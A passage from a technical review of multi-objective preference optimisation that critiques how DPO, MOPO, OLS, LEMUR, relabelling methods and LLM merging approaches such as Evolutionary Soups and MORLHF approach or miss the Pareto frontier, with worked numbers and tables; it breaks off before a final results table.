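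- The weighted dataset has labels based on the single reward w·r₁ + (1 − w)·r₂.

They trained a neural network on each dataset with DPO. For comparison, they trained MOPO and calculated the direct constrained solution, with its threshold on r₂ at each prompt. From plots of the resulting rewards, they concluded that all the DPO policies miss large parts of the frontier, while the constrained solution and MOPO come close to it. Agnihotri's (2025) dissertation, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, presents the same comparison, so it is not independent evidence.

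### What DPO should learn from each dataset

Agnihotri and colleagues argue that the joint dataset discards every comparison with a real trade-off. That would be true if the labels had no noise, but the Bradley-Terry model makes them random. Suppose y leads y′ by a on r₁ and by b on r₂. If the two labels agree, the probability that both favour y is

σ(a)σ(b) / (σ(a)σ(b) + σ(−a)σ(−b)) = σ(a + b),

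because σ(−a)/σ(a) = e⁻ᵃ. The joint dataset therefore has exactly the labels that an annotator with the reward r₁ + r₂ would give. It also keeps many conflicting pairs. On Set A, it keeps 49.8% of the comparisons between the two ends of the frontier, y = 0 and y = 1/4. On Set B every pair conflicts, so without noise the joint dataset would be empty.

The table gives the policy DPO should find with unlimited data, a negligible KL penalty and a flexible enough network. Its average r₁ and r₂ are in brackets.

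| Dataset | Reward behind the labels | Best policy on Set A | Best policy on Set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | r₁ | y = 1/4: (1.968, −0.522) | y = 1: (2.333, −0.307) |
| r₂ | r₂ | y = 0: (1.718, −0.460) | y = 0: (0.333, 0.386) |
| joint | r₁ + r₂ | y = 0.149: (1.955, −0.482) | y = 1: (2.333, −0.307) |
| weighted, w = 0.5 | (r₁ + r₂)/2 | y = 0.149: (1.955, −0.482) | y = 1: (2.333, −0.307) |

All of these points lie on the true frontier averaged over prompts. If a trained DPO policy falls below the frontier, the cause must be the penalty, the amount of data, the network or the optimiser.

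The penalty alone could explain a visible gap on Set A, where the rewards vary little. With a uniform reference policy, β = 0.1 and equal weights, the exact penalised optimum scores (1.938, −0.551). The fixed answer y = 1/4 dominates this optimum, whose r₂ is lower than that of any point on the frontier. The joint dataset's reward is twice as large, which has the same effect as halving β, and its penalised optimum scores (1.945, −0.515). Agnihotri and colleagues do not report the β they used for DPO in this study.

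They do not report the number of comparisons either. On Set A, only one uniformly drawn pair in 16 has both responses between 0 and 1/4, where the undominated answers lie. Even 1,000 comparisons between y = 0 and y = 1/4 would give a standard error of 0.063 for their difference in r₂, which is about as large as the difference itself. A network can do better by pooling information from neighbouring responses, but a small dataset could still be too noisy to show the trade-off.

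### How MOPO works

MOPO maximises a primary objective subject to thresholds on the others, all measured as the probability of beating a response from a fixed comparison policy. Let p(y) be this probability on the primary objective and q_k(y) the probability on secondary objective k. MOPO alternates between the following steps:

1. **Weight the responses.** Each secondary objective has a multiplier λ_k, which is zero or positive. For the current multipliers, MOPO gives each response the weight ρ(y) = exp((p(y) + Σ_k λ_k q_k(y))/τ − 1), where τ is again the price of straying. The weight estimates how much more or less often the new policy should give that response than the reference policy does.
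2. **Estimate the secondary objectives cautiously.** A small dataset can overstate a win rate. MOPO therefore looks for the reweighting of the data that makes each secondary objective look worst, while staying within a KL divergence of ε from the original data.
3. **Adjust the multipliers.** If the cautious estimate is below the threshold, λ_k rises. If it is above the threshold, λ_k falls towards zero.
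4. **Extract a policy.** With a short list of responses, MOPO multiplies each reference probability by ρ(y) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A language model has too many possible responses for this, so MOPO trains it to imitate the recorded responses, counting each in proportion to ρ(y).
5. **Move the reference policy and the thresholds.** At regular intervals, an earlier version of the trained policy becomes the new reference. Each threshold becomes a fraction of what that version achieved.

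The first step maximises a weighted sum, as the equivalence between thresholds and weights implies. MOPO learns these weights from the thresholds instead of taking them from the user.

The language-model experiments use τ = 0.08, which gives a response that wins 90% of the time on the primary objective 148 times the weight of one that wins half the time, if the two are equal on the other objectives. They also use ε = 0.15, which gives a response that wins half of its comparisons a cautious estimate of only 23%. This margin stays the same as the dataset grows, whereas a statistical confidence interval would narrow.

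The thresholds move every 500 steps, to 99.95% of the earlier policy's level. If the policy fell to the threshold each time, 20 reductions over 10,000 steps would lower the threshold by only 1% in total. This schedule targets gains on the primary objective that barely reduce the others, so a single run does not cover the whole frontier.

Updating the reference policy each round gradually weakens the KL penalty. If the multipliers stay fixed and each round reaches its exact optimum, the exponents add up, and ten rounds give the same policy as one round with a tenth of the penalty. The policy can then approach the unpenalised frontier, an advantage that a DPO run with a fixed reference policy lacks, but it may also end up far from the original model.

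Two of the published formulas need correcting. One is the formula for ρ, which omits the requirement that the new policy's probabilities add up to 1. MOPO restores this requirement only when extracting the policy. Suppose there are two equally likely responses, where the first wins 75% of the time on the primary objective and 25% on the secondary, and the second does the reverse. With τ = 0.08 and a multiplier of zero, their weights are about 4,337 and 8.4. The secondary objective's win rate, estimated from these unscaled weights, is 545, far above a threshold of 0.5, so the multiplier stays at zero. But the extracted policy gives the first response 99.8% of the time and wins only about 25% of the time on the secondary objective. Agnihotri and colleagues report that their language models respond to the thresholds, so their code presumably rescales the weights earlier.

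The other error is in the cautious estimate, where the version for implementation omits the minus sign that the derivation has in the exponent. Without it, the formula gives the most favourable reweighting instead of the least favourable, so the 50% win rate in the example above becomes 77% instead of 23%.

### The three-action check

Agnihotri and colleagues also tested whether MOPO solves a problem small enough to check by hand. The problem has no prompt, the reference policy is uniform over three actions, and the trained policy has one parameter per action. They trained the policy for 20,000 steps on batches of 12 comparisons, using three tiny datasets and several values of τ.

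In the first dataset, both objectives rank the actions in the same order, and MOPO learned to choose the best one. In the second, action 1 is best on the first objective and action 3 is best on the second, while action 2 loses to both. MOPO divided its probability equally between actions 1 and 3. The third dataset has only two comparisons, both between actions 1 and 2. Action 1 wins both on the first objective, and each action wins one on the second. Action 3 never appears, and MOPO gave it less probability as τ fell. Raising τ moved all the policies towards the uniform reference policy.

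These results show that the optimiser can follow MOPO's formula when noise is not a problem. With three comparisons in a dataset, training uses each about 80,000 times. The first dataset has no trade-off, so any reasonable method should pass. In the second, every mixture of actions 1 and 3 is on the frontier, and the thresholds should determine which mixture is chosen. MOPO's formula gives the two actions equal probability only when the multiplier is 1, and Agnihotri and colleagues do not state the threshold that produced this result. In the third, the data do not show whether action 3 is good or bad, so avoiding it is cautious but not demonstrably optimal.

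They also state that MOPO overfits less than DPO-style methods, but their check does not include a DPO run. There is a theoretical reason to expect less overfitting. If one response wins every recorded comparison, DPO can keep lowering its loss by making that response more and more likely, whereas MOPO's weights stay finite because a win probability cannot exceed 1.

### Do existing methods miss the frontier?

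The synthetic study does not establish that existing methods fail to reach the frontier. Agnihotri and colleagues define the weighted dataset for "some" w between 0 and 1 and report no sweep over weights. A fair test would train a DPO policy for each of many weights, as a constrained method needs a run for each of many thresholds. In theory, this sweep would trace all of Set A's frontier. Agnihotri and colleagues also report no distances, coverage scores or repeated runs for these experiments, so readers cannot tell how large the gaps are or whether they exceed the noise.

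The direct constrained solution has an advantage over DPO because it uses the exact reward functions, while DPO must infer them from random labels. Its success shows that a solver can find good answers when given the rewards. Comparing MOPO with DPO is fairer because both learn from labels, but both methods would need the same number of labeled comparisons and similar effective penalties.

Agnihotri and colleagues do not say which policies their plotted frontier allows, and on Set B the choice of allowed policies determines the result. The table shows where the direct constrained solution with a threshold of 0, which always answers y = x, lies relative to the frontier under five definitions of that frontier. It compares r₁ values at r₂ = 0.

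| Frontier on Set B | Position of the constrained solution |
|---|---|
| one prompt at a time, fixed answers | on the frontier, as is every fixed answer |
| one prompt at a time, random answers allowed | below it: at x = 0.5, r₁ is 1.00 and the frontier's is 1.42 |
| average over prompts, same fixed answer to every prompt | beyond it: r₁ is 1.333 and the frontier's is 1.027 |
| average over prompts, answers may vary with the prompt | below it: r₁ is 1.333 and the frontier's is 1.695 |
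| undominated points pooled from all prompts | on the frontier only at x = 1 |

Under the first definition, every policy with fixed answers, including an untrained one, reaches the frontier. Under the fourth, which matches how researchers usually score language models, even the constrained solution falls well short of it. None of these definitions supports the general conclusion that constrained optimisation reaches the frontier and weighted sums do not.

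The synthetic study did not include Rewards-in-Context or Rewarded Soups. Agnihotri and colleagues dismiss both by objecting to single combined rewards, but that objection does not apply to Rewards-in-Context, whose prompts contain the separate scores. The study did not run MODPO either, and instead treats DPO on the weighted dataset as equivalent. That is reasonable for one weighting, because both methods have the same optimum, but it does not show what MODPO achieves over a sweep of weightings.

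They cite Rewards-in-Context and Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, for the broader claim that earlier methods rarely reach even a known frontier. The second paper introduces HaM, which trains several policies together to maximise their joint hypervolume. Its experiments are on text generation, where the frontier is unknown.

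The three-answer problem shows that HaM can also fall short of the true frontier. To compute the hypervolume, Mukherjee and colleagues score a policy on each objective by the log-probability it gives to recorded responses, weighted by their rewards, rather than by its average reward. If A, B and C are equally common in the data, the best policy for helpfulness alone gives each answer a probability proportional to its helpfulness, which is 71% for A and 29% for C. That policy has average rewards of (0.829, 0.114), and a lottery between A and B with average rewards of (0.857, 0.143) dominates it.

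Agnihotri and colleagues also describe the labels inconsistently. Their main text gives the usual Bradley-Terry formula, but their appendix omits the exponentials and gives the probability of preferring y over y′ as r(x, y)/(r(x, y) + r(x, y′)). This reverses preferences when both rewards are negative. On Set A at x = 0.5, y = 0 has a higher r₂ than y = 1. The usual formula gives a 73% probability of preferring y = 0, but the appendix formula gives only 24%. On Set B at the same prompt, the two values of r₂ have opposite signs, and the appendix formula gives a "probability" of 3.44. The appendix formula is probably a misprint, since a program could hardly have used it to generate Set B's labels.

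### What comparisons reveal about the rewards

Learning rewards from comparisons adds error to the frontier that even a perfect optimiser cannot remove. Suppose annotators judge each objective separately, and each learned reward is within e of the true one for every response, ignoring constants that depend only on the prompt, which cancel in a comparison. Every policy's average learned rewards are then within e of its average true rewards. A policy that maximises a weighted sum of the learned rewards therefore comes within 2e of the best true weighted sum, so no other policy can beat it by more than 2e on every objective at once. On Set A, an error of 0.03 per reward allows a shortfall of 0.06, which is almost the frontier's entire range in r₂.

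With separate judgements for each objective, researchers can at least recover each reward. If annotators instead give one overall preference based on their own fixed weighting, researchers can recover only the weighted sum. Infinitely many pairs of rewards have the same sum, so even unlimited data would not determine the rest of the frontier.

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, study an intermediate case. An expert compares two trajectories (sequences of situations and actions) and can say that the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable because each is better in a different way. Let δ list the first trajectory's lead on each of d objectives. The four labels have these scores, and each label's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score:

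- first better: half the sum of δ
- second better: minus half the sum of δ
- equal: α
- incomparable: γ√d × (standard deviation of δ) + β

Here α and β set the expert's general tendency to give the last two labels, and γ sets the expert's sensitivity to conflict. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, two trajectories with identical rewards get the label "equal" 48% of the time. If one trajectory instead leads by 2 on one objective and trails by 2 on another, the most likely label is "incomparable", at 47%.

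The labels depend on δ only through its sum and its spread. Drago and colleagues prove that, with linear rewards and sufficiently varied comparisons, the labels identify the sum of the objectives exactly but leave some uncertainty about how they differ. With two objectives, the labels do not determine which is which, although a person could easily name them afterwards. They also do not separate γ from the size of the conflict. If the learner assumes a γ twice the true value, the learned objectives are half as far apart as the true ones. Putting all the weight on one learned objective then puts only 75% of the weight on the corresponding true objective. On Set A, this would restrict the policies to answers between 0.099 and 0.196, which cover about an eighth of the frontier's range in r₁.

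With three objectives, infinitely many reward functions fit the labels equally well, even if the learner knows γ. For example, leads of (3, 0, 0) and (−1, 2, 2) have the same sum and the same spread, so they produce the same labels. A learner could apply the transformation that takes the first lead to the second to every trajectory's rewards and still fit the data perfectly. If a user then put all the weight on the learner's first objective, the policy would be trained with weights of −1/3, 2/3 and 2/3 on the true objectives, and so would learn to do badly on the objective the user asked for.

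Drago and colleagues also bound the resulting frontier error. Even with unlimited data and the correct γ, another policy may beat the learned one on all three objectives at once by up to a quarter of the largest objective's range. The learned policy remains Pareto optimal if the weights are close enough to equal or if there are only two objectives. The ambiguity disappears if annotators also know which weights to apply when they judge each pair, but their task is then more demanding.

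### Error from a limited number of comparisons

Drago and colleagues' bound on the frontier error has two parts. The first shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/4), where N is the number of comparisons, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. The second is proportional to the square root of the share of pairs that the expert calls incomparable, and more data does not reduce it. The bound holds for two objectives, and for three if their weights are close enough to equal. Drago and colleagues describe it as loose, so the actual error may shrink faster.

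The second part arises because training may stop at a local optimum. An expert labels a pair "incomparable" whether the first trajectory is faster and the second safer or the other way round, so the learner has to decide which explanation fits each pair. This makes the problem non-convex, and Drago and colleagues prove that no model with the properties they require can avoid it. Yet these labels are also the ones that show the conflict between objectives. With two objectives, a learner can find the best overall fit by solving a finite number of convex problems, which removes the second part. It is still unknown whether an efficient method exists for three objectives.

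Drago and colleagues illustrate the theory on a five-by-five grid with known rewards. The objectives are to reach the target cell in the bottom-right corner, to reach the top row and, in the three-objective version, to avoid obstacles. In each of ten runs, a simulated expert labelled 5,000 pairs of 20-step trajectories. With two objectives, the learner recovered the target reward almost exactly and the top-row reward up to a constant. With three, it wrongly included part of the obstacle penalty in the other two rewards, and the learned top-row reward was positive at the target cell.

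The conditions were favourable because the expert followed the same model that the learner fitted, and the learner knew the true γ. Drago and colleagues compare maps of the rewards but do not measure how far policies trained on those rewards would be from the true frontier.

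## Experiments on sequential decision tasks with computable frontiers

In the synthetic problems so far, a policy gives one response and receives its scores at once. In a sequential task, it acts many times, and each action changes the situation it faces next. Training has to find good outcomes by trial and error and identify which earlier actions led to a delayed reward. If one network serves every weighting, training on one weighting can also damage what the network learned for another. When the task is small, an experimenter can still compute the frontier and measure how far these difficulties leave the learned policies from it.

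### Deep Sea Treasure

The classic task of this kind is Deep Sea Treasure. A submarine starts in the top-left corner of a grid and moves one cell up, down, left or right at a time. Every move costs 1, and the episode ends when the submarine reaches one of ten treasures. The objectives are treasure and time. As *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, the exact frontier comes from the shortest route to each treasure. Researchers use two sets of treasure values:

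| Moves needed | Original value | Convex version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 3 | 11.5 |
| 7 | 5 | 14.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 15.1 |
| 9 | 16 | 16.1 |
| 13 | 24 | 19.6 |
| 14 | 50 | 20.3 |
| 17 | 74 | 22.4 |
| 19 | 124 | 23.7 |

With the original treasure values, the frontier of fixed routes bows inward, and every weighted sum favours either the nearest treasure or the farthest. In *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022), a single network that takes the desired outcome as an input found all ten points on this frontier, while a baseline called RA found only the two extremes. Whether RA failed depends on whether policies may randomise. If they may, RA's two routes and random choices between them make up the whole frontier. For example, a submarine that heads for the farthest treasure with probability 4/9, and otherwise for the nearest, takes 9 moves on average and collects an average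 of 55.7, compared with 16 for the fixed route that takes 9 moves.

With the convex values, the frontier bows outward, so a weighted sum can single out every treasure except the one worth 20.3, which lies exactly on the line between its neighbours. *gTLO* (2022) lists being able to choose the frontier's shape as one of the task's key features.

The task also tests exploration. The nearest treasure is one move away and ends the episode, whereas the most valuable one takes 19 moves to reach, with no treasure reward along the way, so a learner can easily settle for the shallow treasures. Success on this task is still weak evidence that a method will work on harder problems. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* (Cassimon et al., 2021) uses proofs to show that the original task is quite basic and not always representative of practical ones. It also introduces a harder version and provides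 its complete frontier.

### Finding every corner of the frontier

In most sequential tasks, you can't read the frontier from a map. Each corner can still be reached by a policy that takes a fixed action in each situation, but there are too many such policies to list. The ten-column version of Deep Sea Treasure has 51 open-water cells and four actions, which allows about 5 × 10³⁰ of them.

Optimistic Linear Support (OLS) finds the corners without a list. On the convex values, with no discounting, it works like this:

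1. It finds the best policy for each objective alone. These collect 0.7 in one move and 23.7 in 19 moves.
2. It calculates the weighting at which the two policies tie, which puts 0.439 on treasure.
3. It finds the best policy for that weighting. The route to the treasure worth 11.5 beats both, so it is a new corner.
4. It repeats the search at the weightings where the new corner ties with its neighbours. If nothing beats a tied pair, the line between them is part of the frontier.

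When several tied weightings remain, OLS first tries the one with the largest possible improvement. On the original values, it stops after three searches because no route beats the two extremes at the weighting where they tie. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) proves that, in a finite task, such a search always ends because finitely many policies produce finitely many tied weightings.

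The result is exact only if each search is exact. With a known map, value iteration can make each search exact by updating each cell's value from those of its neighbours until the values stop changing. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) instead combines OLS with neural networks, and states that the true set is then unknown and that nobody can bound the error.

Another approach traces the frontier from one policy to the next. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) starts from one optimal policy and evaluates every policy that differs from it in a single state, which means 153 policies in Deep Sea Treasure. The undominated ones reveal the adjoining edges and corners, and the search continues from there. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues found two corners in Deep Sea Treasure where searching through single-state changes fails because several policies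 earn exactly the same rewards. They prove that a path of such changes along the frontier still exists, but following all the tied policies would take exponential time, so they use OLS.

Some tasks have structure that makes the frontier faster to compute. Luo and Pappas apply their exact method for average costs to a sensor that must balance the receiver's estimation error against how often it transmits. Each corner of the frontier is a threshold rule, under which the sensor transmits once enough time has passed since its last successful update. At each corner, the method checks only the two neighbouring thresholds, so it finds the whole frontier without solving any optimisation problem. When 30% of transmissions succeed, one threshold is optimal for every penalty per transmission from 108.7 to 178.1, so a sweep of penalties in that range would keep returning the same policy.

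*A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) shows the same waste on a task with four situations and two actions. The exact frontier has corners at about (0, 5.17), (0.25, 5.03), (1.01, 2.84) and (1.82, 0), so a sweep of 100 weightings produced only four different reward vectors. CAPQL, which adds a bonus for random behaviour, reached points between the corners, but a bonus large enough to spread the points out also pushed them off the frontier. Kubo and colleagues instead used the smoothed Tchebycheff formula and penalised each update for departing from the previous policy. Their points lay close to the frontier and were spread more evenly along it.

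They then trained a single network with this method on eight larger tasks. Its average hypervolume rank among six methods was 1.75, compared with 4.25 for linear weights. For expected utility, the ranks were 3.12 and 3.88, with overlapping confidence intervals. These ranks compare the methods with one another and don't measure how far any method is from the true frontier.

### Imitating experts who disagree

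Sheebaelhamd and colleagues measured distances from an exact frontier to test whether a learner can stay on it by imitating experts who are already there but have different priorities. In each of three small tasks, two experts each maximised a single objective. In Deep Sea Treasure, one minimised time and the other sought the most valuable treasure. The learner saw only the experts' actions, and the researchers scored it with the linear-program gap, averaged over 100 trials.

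The experiments compared three ways of using the demonstrations. Pooling trains one policy on all of them. Isolation trains a separate policy on each expert's data. The proposed method, MA-BC, also trains one policy per expert, but it shares data between experts from every situation in which their demonstrations show no disagreement.

The pooled policy stayed off the frontier however much data it was trained on. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, another policy beats it on every objective by a third of the highest possible return. The failure comes from the training objective, which is to copy the average action in each situation. Training optimises that objective correctly, and the policy class is not a limit, since a table of probabilities can express any policy here. In Deep Sea Treasure, the nearest policy on the frontier randomises in a single cell, between two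 adjacent treasures. The pooled policy randomises in every cell where the demonstrations disagree, so it can change course repeatedly on the way to a treasure.

Another task is a Y-shaped maze with gold at the end of one branch, a gem at the end of the other, and a 10% risk of death at every step in the stem. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues attribute the pooled policy's failure in this maze to the fork, which they call the only point where the experts disagree. But randomising only at the fork would keep the policy on the line between the two experts. The experts must also disagree along the branches, because trials start in random cells and a gold-seeker that starts in the gem branch has to turn back.

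Isolation and MA-BC both converged to the frontier, and MA-BC needed less data. The number of demonstrations an isolated learner needs from its own expert grows in proportion to the number of situations. With MA-BC, it depends only on the number of situations where the experts disagree, provided their routes overlap enough. Sharing demonstrations can mislead a learner at first. With five demonstrations from each expert, the time-saving learner copied several moves that led away from the nearest treasure. With 50, it had seen its own expert choose a different move in nearly all of those situations.

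### LEMUR: rewards learned from teachers

Imitation needs experts who are already optimal. LEMUR, by Adikari and colleagues, instead learns from teachers that only compare pairs of short clips of behaviour. Each teacher is a program with its own fixed weighting of the task's hidden rewards. In the running-robot task MO-Cheetah, for example, one teacher favours speed and the other a slow, energy-efficient gait. LEMUR learns a separate reward model for each teacher and trains six policies, each with a different weighting of the teachers. Whenever a reward model changes, LEMUR recalculates the rewards of all stored experience.

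The true frontier is unknown in all four of Adikari and colleagues' main tasks, so as a stand-in they train an "oracle", the same algorithm with access to the teachers' true scores. The difference between LEMUR and the oracle measures the performance lost by learning the rewards, but both could miss the same part of the frontier. An oracle also isn't an upper limit. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a method that learned from preferences exceeded its oracle's hypervolume on Fruit Tree, a benchmark with six objectives.

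In Adikari and colleagues' learning curves, LEMUR came closer to the oracle than any of five baselines. The score for each teacher is the best recent return that any policy in the set achieved, however, so two specialists with no compromise between them could score perfectly. The measure also gives LEMUR six chances against one for each single-policy baseline. PbMORL, which pools all the comparisons into one reward model, also has six policies, so it provides a fairer comparison:

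| Task | Hypervolume, LEMUR | Hypervolume, PbMORL |
|---|---|---|
| MO-LunarLander (×10⁴) | 1.10 ± 0.03 | 1.09 ± 0.06 |
| MO-Hopper (×10⁶) | 3.67 ± 0.28 | 2.27 ± 0.03 |
| MO-Cheetah (×10⁷) | 4.86 ± 0.13 | 4.90 ± 0.12 |
| MO-MetaWorld (×10⁶) | 2.40 ± 0.97 | 3.03 ± 2.25 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations over five seeds. LEMUR has a clear advantage only on MO-Hopper, where its reward models also ranked situations most accurately. Their correlation with the true scores was 0.945 on MO-Hopper, 0.710 on MO-Cheetah, and 0.520 on MO-MetaWorld.

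On MO-Cheetah, the method still learned adequate policies with 260 comparisons per teacher instead of the usual 3,900, and it tolerated 15% wrong labels reasonably well. Adikari and colleagues also acted as the teachers themselves, giving 200 comparisons each. This experiment shows that people can supply the feedback, but it does not test teachers unfamiliar with the method.

### Relabelling and the loss of coverage

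Bonin and colleagues studied a training shortcut that makes a preference-conditioned policy forget most of its preferences. The shortcut comes from goal-reaching tasks. If a robot tries to reach one place and ends up in another, its attempt is still a good example of how to reach the second place, so the learner can relabel the goal. With several objectives, the learner relabels the weights instead. If a policy receives weights of (0.5, 0.5) and earns rewards of (9, 1), the learner stores the episode as if the weights had been (0.9, 0.1).

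Earning rewards in a ratio that matches a set of weights doesn't make the behaviour good for those weights. For example, a hopping robot that shuffles briefly and falls over achieves some ratio of speed to energy use, but nobody would want that behaviour, however they weighted the two.

Bonin and colleagues tested four algorithms on nine simulated control tasks, changing only how the learner stored and reused experience. The usual relabelling formula set negative rewards to zero, so it could never put weight on a cost such as energy. They corrected this before the main comparison, but relabelling still reduced expected utility in 19 of the 36 combinations of algorithm and task, by up to four standard deviations. It improved expected utility in one combination, and the other 16 showed no clear difference.

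In the harmed combinations, abandoned preference mass averaged 69%, so the policies performed much worse than before on most weightings. The network was fitting a narrow set of weightings well and no longer training on the rest. Noisy labels don't explain the harm, since the network's prediction errors were smaller on relabelled data in 34 of 36 combinations. On a two-objective hopping task, relabelling half of the experience did no harm, relabelling three-quarters lowered the result by about half a standard deviation, and relabelling everything lowered it by 3.5 standard deviations.

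The remedy is to store a mix of 75% requested weighting and 25% achieved weighting. If the requested weighting was (0.2, 0.8) and the achieved weighting was (0.9, 0.1), the learner stores (0.375, 0.625). When this same mix was used for every combination, 16 of the 19 harmed combinations recovered and the abandoned share fell to 6%, although one previously unaffected combination got worse. The networks were the same throughout, so they could evidently express the lost trade-offs, and training had failed to keep them.

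Bonin and colleagues did not know the true frontier in any of these tasks. Their baseline was the same algorithm without relabelling, so missing a region that the baseline never learned would not count as a loss. On one four-legged robot task, the blend clearly beat the baseline, so the baseline cannot have been on the frontier there.

### What carries over to language models

A language model also makes a sequence of decisions, one per token, and a reward model usually scores only the finished text. Fine-tuning therefore shares with Deep Sea Treasure the problem of working out which decisions led to a late reward. Exploration is less of a problem in fine-tuning, which starts from a model that already writes sensible responses, while the submarine in Deep Sea Treasure starts with no knowledge. However, a good response that the reference policy almost never gives can still be as hard to find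 as the deepest treasure.

Pooling conflicting experts should do less harm in language models than in Deep Sea Treasure. The submarine's cell does not show which expert the submarine has been following, but a language model conditions on all its earlier tokens, which often reveal the expert. A model that fits the pooled responses exactly gives one expert's response each time, chosen at random. Its average rewards therefore lie on the straight line between the experts' average rewards, which is below the frontier only if the frontier bows outward. MA-BC's remedy transfers less well to language models because it detects disagreement when two experts face the same situation, and two long responses to a prompt rarely share more than their opening words.

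The exact methods do not scale to language models. Value iteration needs a value for every situation, and every partial response is a separate situation. OLS also relies on a finite number of corners, which a KL penalty smooths away. CAPQL's bonus for randomness is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a uniform reference policy, so its bias on the four-situation task is a small, exactly measured example of the bias that a fixed reference causes in fine-tuning. Moving the reference at each update removed the bias on that task, but in a language model it risks the same drift as MOPO's moving reference.

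Coverage collapse is the most direct warning for preference-conditioned language models. Rewards-in-Context also labels responses with what they achieved, by writing their scores into the prompt. It may not suffer the same collapse, because those scores are accurate, whereas a relabelled weighting may not match the preferences of anyone who would want the response. Researchers can check by training the model with and without a change to its labels and comparing the two versions at each weighting, which doesn't require knowing the true frontier.

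## Comparisons on language models, where the frontier is unknown

On real text, nobody can compute the frontier, so researchers compare methods with one another, mostly by a similar procedure. They take an open model, often with about 7 billion parameters, fine-tune it on example responses, and train copies with each method. To save memory, many use LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. The prompts come from public datasets: HH-RLHF for the Helpful Assistant task, Reddit posts for Reddit Summary, and BeaverTails or PKU-SafeRLHF for questions that invite harmful answers. Public reward models score the responses on two or three objectives. The researchers evaluate each method at a grid of weightings, such as 0, 0.1, …, 1, average the scores over hundreds or thousands of test prompts, and plot the methods' results together.

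Each objective is only what its reward model measures. For humour, Lee and colleagues use a classifier that in practice scores brief, casual replies higher than long explanations.

Some researchers replace the true frontier with a pooled reference set, but this only lets them rank the methods against each other. Others use MORLHF as the reference, because a model trained for one weighting should do at least as well on that weighting as a model trained for all of them.

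### How far to trust MORLHF

*Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab and colleagues, 2026) treats MORLHF as an upper bound for its method, which extends weight merging. The method starts with one LoRA expert per objective. At each layer, a small gating network uses the model's internal state to set how much of each expert's adjustment to add, so the blend can vary with the prompt and between layers. An evolutionary search maintains a population of 20 gating networks for two objectives and 40 for three. In each generation, it recombines and perturbs them, scores them on fresh prompts, and keeps those that add the most hypervolume. A user's weights then select one gating network from the final population.

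The table shows each method's weighted score, averaged over the grid. Scores on each objective run from 0 for the worst model to 1 for the best. The objectives are helpfulness and safety for Beaver, three measures of summary quality for Summary, and harmlessness, helpfulness and humour for Assistant. HoE trains its own network to mix experts, using gradients instead of evolution.

| Method | Beaver | Summary | Assistant |
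|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | 0.709 | 0.659 | 0.746 |
| Evolutionary Soups | 0.776 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| Multi-objective decoding | 0.751 | 0.670 | 0.700 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.750 | 0.665 | 0.701 |
| HoE | 0.743 | 0.640 | 0.690 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.491 | 0.585 | 0.671 |

MORLHF leads only on Assistant. On Beaver, even plain weight merging beats it. The MORLHF run with all its weight on safety scored 0.651 on safety, while the safety expert, which Rewarded Soups returns for the same weighting, scored 0.960. Both had the same goal, and Kong and colleagues list the same learning rate, number of epochs and KL settings for them. The most likely explanation is that the MORLHF run failed to find a policy that nearly identical training produced in the safety expert, which may be why merging does better on Beaver.

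The MORLHF run with 90% of its weight on safety did even worse, with a weighted score of 0.486 against 0.870 for Rewarded Soups. On the other nine weightings, Evolutionary Soups averaged 0.745, MORLHF 0.740 and Rewarded Soups 0.713. Two poor runs therefore account for most of MORLHF's deficit. Kong and colleagues trained MORLHF only once per weighting, so their results do not show how often such runs fail.

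Researchers can detect some failures of this kind without knowing the frontier. As the weights change, a fixed model's weighted score follows a straight line. The best available score at each weighting is the highest of these lines, so its graph can never rise above a straight line joining two of its points. MORLHF's scores on Beaver do rise above such a line. The run with 40% of the weight on helpfulness scores 0.737, while the runs at 30% and 50% score 0.680 and 0.592. The 40% model would average 0.737 over those two neighbouring weightings, so it must beat at least one of the models trained for them by 0.10 or more. A KL penalty could explain this if the 40% model had moved further from the reference policy, but the raw rewards are still below what the same set of runs achieved.

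The comparison also favors Evolutionary Soups because Kong and colleagues score it on the best match from its whole population, but score each baseline on the model it assigns to a weighting. On Beaver, the published scores for Rewarded Soups imply that its models for 10% and 90% weight on helpfulness had rewards of about (0.06, 0.96) and (0.98, 0.05). If users could pick the better of these two models for every weighting from 10% to 90%, the average for Rewarded Soups would rise from 0.750 to about 0.764, more than half of the way to the 0.776 for Evolutionary Soups.

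Evolutionary Soups finds compromises that merging misses. Compared with the two extreme models, it gains 0.025, 0.096 and 0.028 at the three middle weightings, and at most 0.001 at the others. Rewarded Soups gains almost nothing by merging at equal weights, where it scores 0.517, compared with about 0.514 for choosing between the two extreme models by coin flip.

### Training one model against its worst weightings

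MAESTRO, the preference-conditioned method of Lee and colleagues, draws its training weightings from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters determine whether balanced or extreme weightings come up more often. At each step, the current model answers eight prompts under weightings drawn from this distribution. An adversary then shifts the distribution towards the weightings with low scores, and the model trains on 64 prompts using weightings from the new distribution. The adversary uses smoothed ranks within the batch instead of raw rewards, so an objective with larger units cannot dominate.

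However, a weighting can have a low score without a large shortfall. As in the preference-gap example, even a perfect model can score lower on balanced weights than on extreme ones, so the adversary may keep selecting balanced weightings where no improvement is possible. Targeting shortfalls would require knowing the best achievable score for each weighting.

The table gives Lee and colleagues' averages over five seeds. Bone Soups merges experts, each trained on a mixture of objectives, and Panacea builds the objective weights into the parameters of a single network. The first two columns use BeaverTails prompts, and the GPU hours are for the first column.

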